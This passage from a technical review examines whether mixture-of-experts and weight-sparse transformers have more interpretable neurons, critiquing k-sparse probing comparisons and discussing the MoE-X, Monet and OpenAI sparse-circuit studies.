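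The toy experts also had considerable superposition. The researchers trained 100 models, each with 100 features to represent and ten experts of ten dimensions each. With ordinary random starting weights, the average expert represented only 0.7 features without superposition, and 461 of the 1,000 experts represented none that way. Routing could in principle replace superposition completely by giving each combination of features that can occur together its own expert, but for 100 features with five present at a time, this would take about 75 million experts.

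The features in these models are independent of one another, while features in text cluster by subject and grammar. Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer to real MoE models. They also use "monosemantic" to mean having less superposition, so their experiments don't test the third step, that less superposition makes neurons legible.

#### Legible neurons in a mixed expert

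Lasy and colleagues object that interpretable weights wouldn't make routing interpretable. Suppose an expert has four neurons, which respond to Java imports, bruises, diodes and brand names. Each neuron has a clear meaning, but the router selects the expert for four unrelated kinds of token, and no short label covers them all. Herbst and colleagues' argument from interpretable neurons to interpretable experts also requires that the tokens reaching an expert form a coherent family, which Lasy and colleagues dispute.

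Their own theory also gives a reason to doubt the second step. If the router groups features that can share neurons with little interference, experts should have more polysemantic neurons. The theory and the toy models therefore lead to different predictions about what is inside an expert, and the obvious way to decide between them is to measure real neurons.

### Probing with a few neurons

The best evidence from full-sized models comes from k-sparse probing, which Gurnee and colleagues proposed in 2023. It tests how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from only k neurons. For each neuron j, the researcher calculates

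aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

and keeps the k neurons with the highest values. A logistic regression then learns to predict the concept from those neurons, and the researcher scores it on tokens it hasn't seen. If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the concept seems to have a neuron of its own. If the score rises a lot with k, the network spreads the concept over many neurons.

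Herbst and colleagues applied this to six dense and six MoE models. Their 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX elements, 20 code elements and ten simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept and each of seven values of k between 1 and 64, they trained a probe on every dense layer or every expert and reported the best probe's F1 score.

MoE models scored higher than dense models for nearly every concept, and their advantage was largest at k = 1, where they were often close to their best possible score. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which has the least sparse routing, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B but still beat the dense models matched with it.

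A high score at k = 1 shows that some neuron tracks the concept, but not that the neuron responds to nothing else. The tokens for the LaTeX concepts came from research papers, and those for the code concepts came from GitHub. A neuron that responded to both function definitions and spices would pass the test for function definitions, because text from GitHub rarely mentions spices. Finding good neurons for 58 concepts also gives little information about the average neuron in a model with over a million neurons.

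### Counting the candidates

Taking the best layer and the best expert gives MoE models many more chances to do well. OLMo-7B has 32 layers, so it has 32 single-neuron probes for each concept. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so it has 1,024. It also has about three times as many neurons to choose from (1,048,576 compared with 352,256).

Training more probes makes it more likely that one will score well by luck, especially when each test is small. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens for each concept. For each expert in an MoE model, they kept only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. They then tested each probe on a quarter of its tokens. A probe on the average OLMoE expert was therefore tested on about 156 tokens, compared with 1,250 for a probe on a layer of OLMo-7B.

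The last column below is the expected best score if every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80 per cent. The calculation assumes average routing rates and independent errors, and uses accuracy instead of F1 for simplicity.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Probes per concept | Test tokens per probe | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 0.86 |
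| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 78 | 0.95 |

In this example, the neurons are equally good in all four models, but the search alone produces both an MoE advantage and a trend with routing sparsity. This doesn't show that the published differences are due to luck, since some probes are better than others, and luck matters less when one is clearly the best. But sparser models in this study tend to have more experts and fewer tokens per expert, so the search could account for at least part of the trend.

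Testing on held-out tokens doesn't solve this problem if the researchers also use the scores on those tokens to choose the best probe. Herbst and colleagues describe a training set and a test set, but no third set for choosing the probe.

Apart from luck, extra candidates can also help by compensating for a flaw in the selection rule, which uses the difference between average activations and ignores how much a neuron varies. Suppose a concept raises one neuron's average from 4 to 5, with a standard deviation of 3, and another's from 0 to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rule selects the first neuron, although the second separates the tokens much better. A dense model has only one single-neuron probe per layer, so this mistake wastes it. OLMoE has 63 other probes in the layer, and its best score counts.

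One useful control would be to shuffle the concept labels among each expert's tokens, or each dense layer's, and repeat the whole search. The best score with shuffled labels would show how high the search can score by chance. Another would be to give the dense model at least as many candidates as OLMoE. Each layer of OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons, which can be split into 64 random groups of 172. Probing each group separately would give the dense model 2,048 probes, twice as many as OLMoE. If OLMoE still led, the number of probes couldn't be the reason. The paper's account of its probing method includes neither control.

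### What the router has already done

Probing only the routed tokens also changes the task, because the router can do much of the classifying when it selects which tokens reach the expert. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and they used the routed tokens because they wanted to measure the representation inside the expert.

The dataset began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but the tokens that reach one expert may not be balanced, and the paper mentions no rebalancing. Suppose the concept is the denominator of a fraction, and the router sends an expert 475 denominators and 25 other tokens. A probe that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. Choosing the expert with the best F1 score would tend to favour experts like this one. Shuffling the labels within each expert would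 reveal the problem, because the shuffled score would be almost as high.

The filter can also hide failures. If only half of all denominators reach an expert, and one of its neurons identifies those perfectly, the neuron gets a perfect score on the routed tokens. Over all tokens, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is 0.67. A fairer test would include every token and set the neuron's activation to zero whenever its expert doesn't run. This would credit the MoE model for other tokens the router keeps away from the expert and penalise it for denominators the router fails to send there. Probing OLMo-7B on just the tokens that reached OLMoE's best expert would also show how much easier those tokens are.

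### Matching the models

Herbst and colleagues paired MoE and dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, from the same family where they could, so the MoE models had far more parameters in total. To check whether total size explains the result, they compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total and about seven times as many active ones. OLMoE still did much better, so a larger total parameter count does not explain the result for this pair. But the two models also differ in their numbers of neurons and probes.

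The models being compared also differ in training data. OLMoE was trained on its own mix of roughly 5 trillion tokens, and a model that saw more code or LaTeX may well develop clearer neurons for them regardless of its architecture. Pairs from different developers differ in even more ways. The cleanest comparison would train a dense model and an MoE model on the same data, which researchers have done on a small scale.

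### MoE-X and Monet

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained eight-layer models on records of chess games. In chess, the position of every piece is known, so a researcher can check what a neuron tracks without relying on a written description. They used two scores, coverage and reconstruction. Coverage is the F1 score of the best neuron for each property of the board, averaged over all properties. Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons.

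They also designed MoE-X, a model meant to be easy to interpret. It changes an ordinary MoE layer in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, which sets many neuron activations to exactly zero. Its router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and favours the experts with the fewest. In the table, "Switch" is an ordinary MoE model. Switch and MoE-X each have eight experts, two of them active, and all the models have the same number of active parameters.

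| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GELU) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense (ReLU) | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, first version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, second version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |

(GELU is a smooth function similar to Swish.)

The Switch result is the most relevant to ordinary MoE models, and it supports Herbst and colleagues. Routing improved both scores and hardly changed the loss when training data and active parameters were held constant. But Switch has 16,384 neurons in the layer and the dense model has 4,096, so coverage is again based on the best neurons from a larger set. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues found that widening a dense model's feed-forward layers also raised coverage. A dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer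 scored 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower model. So at least some of the advantage may come from having more neurons, which is practical in an MoE model because it doesn't run them all.

The special design mainly improves reconstruction, and most of that gain comes from ReLU. Adding ReLU to the experts raised the score from 0.734 to 0.829, while adding only the new router raised it to 0.740. ReLU cut the average number of nonzero neurons from about 4,091 to 166. But the dense model did slightly worse with ReLU than with GELU, so sparser activations don't always help.

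Yang and colleagues also trained MoE-X on ordinary web text. On one collection of web pages, the smaller version had a perplexity of 19.42, which was better than the 22.83 of a dense model of the GPT-2 design but slightly worse than the 18.36 of Switch, an ordinary MoE model. The larger MoE-X did better than the larger Switch. The comparison with the dense model favours MoE-X, which had 180 million active parameters to the dense model's 124 million.

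To measure interpretability on text, they drew 1,000 neurons at random and scored a language model's descriptions of them by detection, using ten test passages from each tenth of the activation range. This is much better evidence about typical neurons than a search for the best one. The smaller MoE-X scored about as well as a sparse autoencoder on the dense model, and the larger one scored higher. But the test had no randomly initialised network as a control, so some of the neurons may just recognise particular words.

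Monet, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a very large number of tiny experts. Lasy and colleagues cite it as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret when there are many more experts. But in the chess experiment, both versions of Monet scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the method that makes so many experts practical, which identifies each expert by a pair of entries from two short lists. Two lists of 100 can cover 10,000 experts, but experts that share an entry also share part of their routing score, so the router can't treat them independently. This is only a hypothesis, and the test came from the designers of a competing model and used chess instead of language. The result also doesn't refute the claim about Monet's routing, because the chess scores measure how well activations match the board, not whether people can describe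 when each expert runs.

### Transformers with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead of the routing in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, so a person has far fewer connections to trace. The activations were also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero.

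The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts as possible, fixing each at its average activation, while keeping the loss below a set limit. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting the nonzero weights between its parts. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit's parts from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

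The figure of 16 partly results from how connections are counted. The procedure removes parts, such as neurons, but not individual connections. If ten neurons read from ten entries of the residual stream, a dense circuit has 100 connections, while a sparse one might have ten. All 100 are counted, even though many may hardly matter. Still, having fewer connections makes a circuit easier to read, which was the aim.

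Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. The most informative one determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This suggests that the model could be misled by an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment, which should raise the average, or by a very long list, which should dilute it. Both caused mistakes in the complete model. Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs is strong evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because a description that only fitted the original examples might not have predicted them.

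The dilution trick also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is some evidence that dense models solve the task in a similar way, although different mechanisms can produce the same mistake.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of lines had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Because the training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one, the results show that the sparse model can serve as a partial translation of the dense model, but not that dense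 models contain the same circuits on their own.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect to train leading models this way. Some neurons in their circuits also had roles outside the task, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

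A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights in one of the OpenAI models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a small dense Pythia model as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of the dense models. This fraction is informative because it excludes zero weights. If 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, counting the zeros as interpretable would give almost any weight-sparse model a near-perfect score.

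Ordinary MoE models have dense weights, so these results don't carry over to them directly. Gao and colleagues think the two kinds of sparsity could work together, though. An MoE model uses only some of its weights on each token, so it might be able to have more nonzero weights without mixing unrelated computations. They suggest training MoE models with sparse weights but haven't reported doing so.
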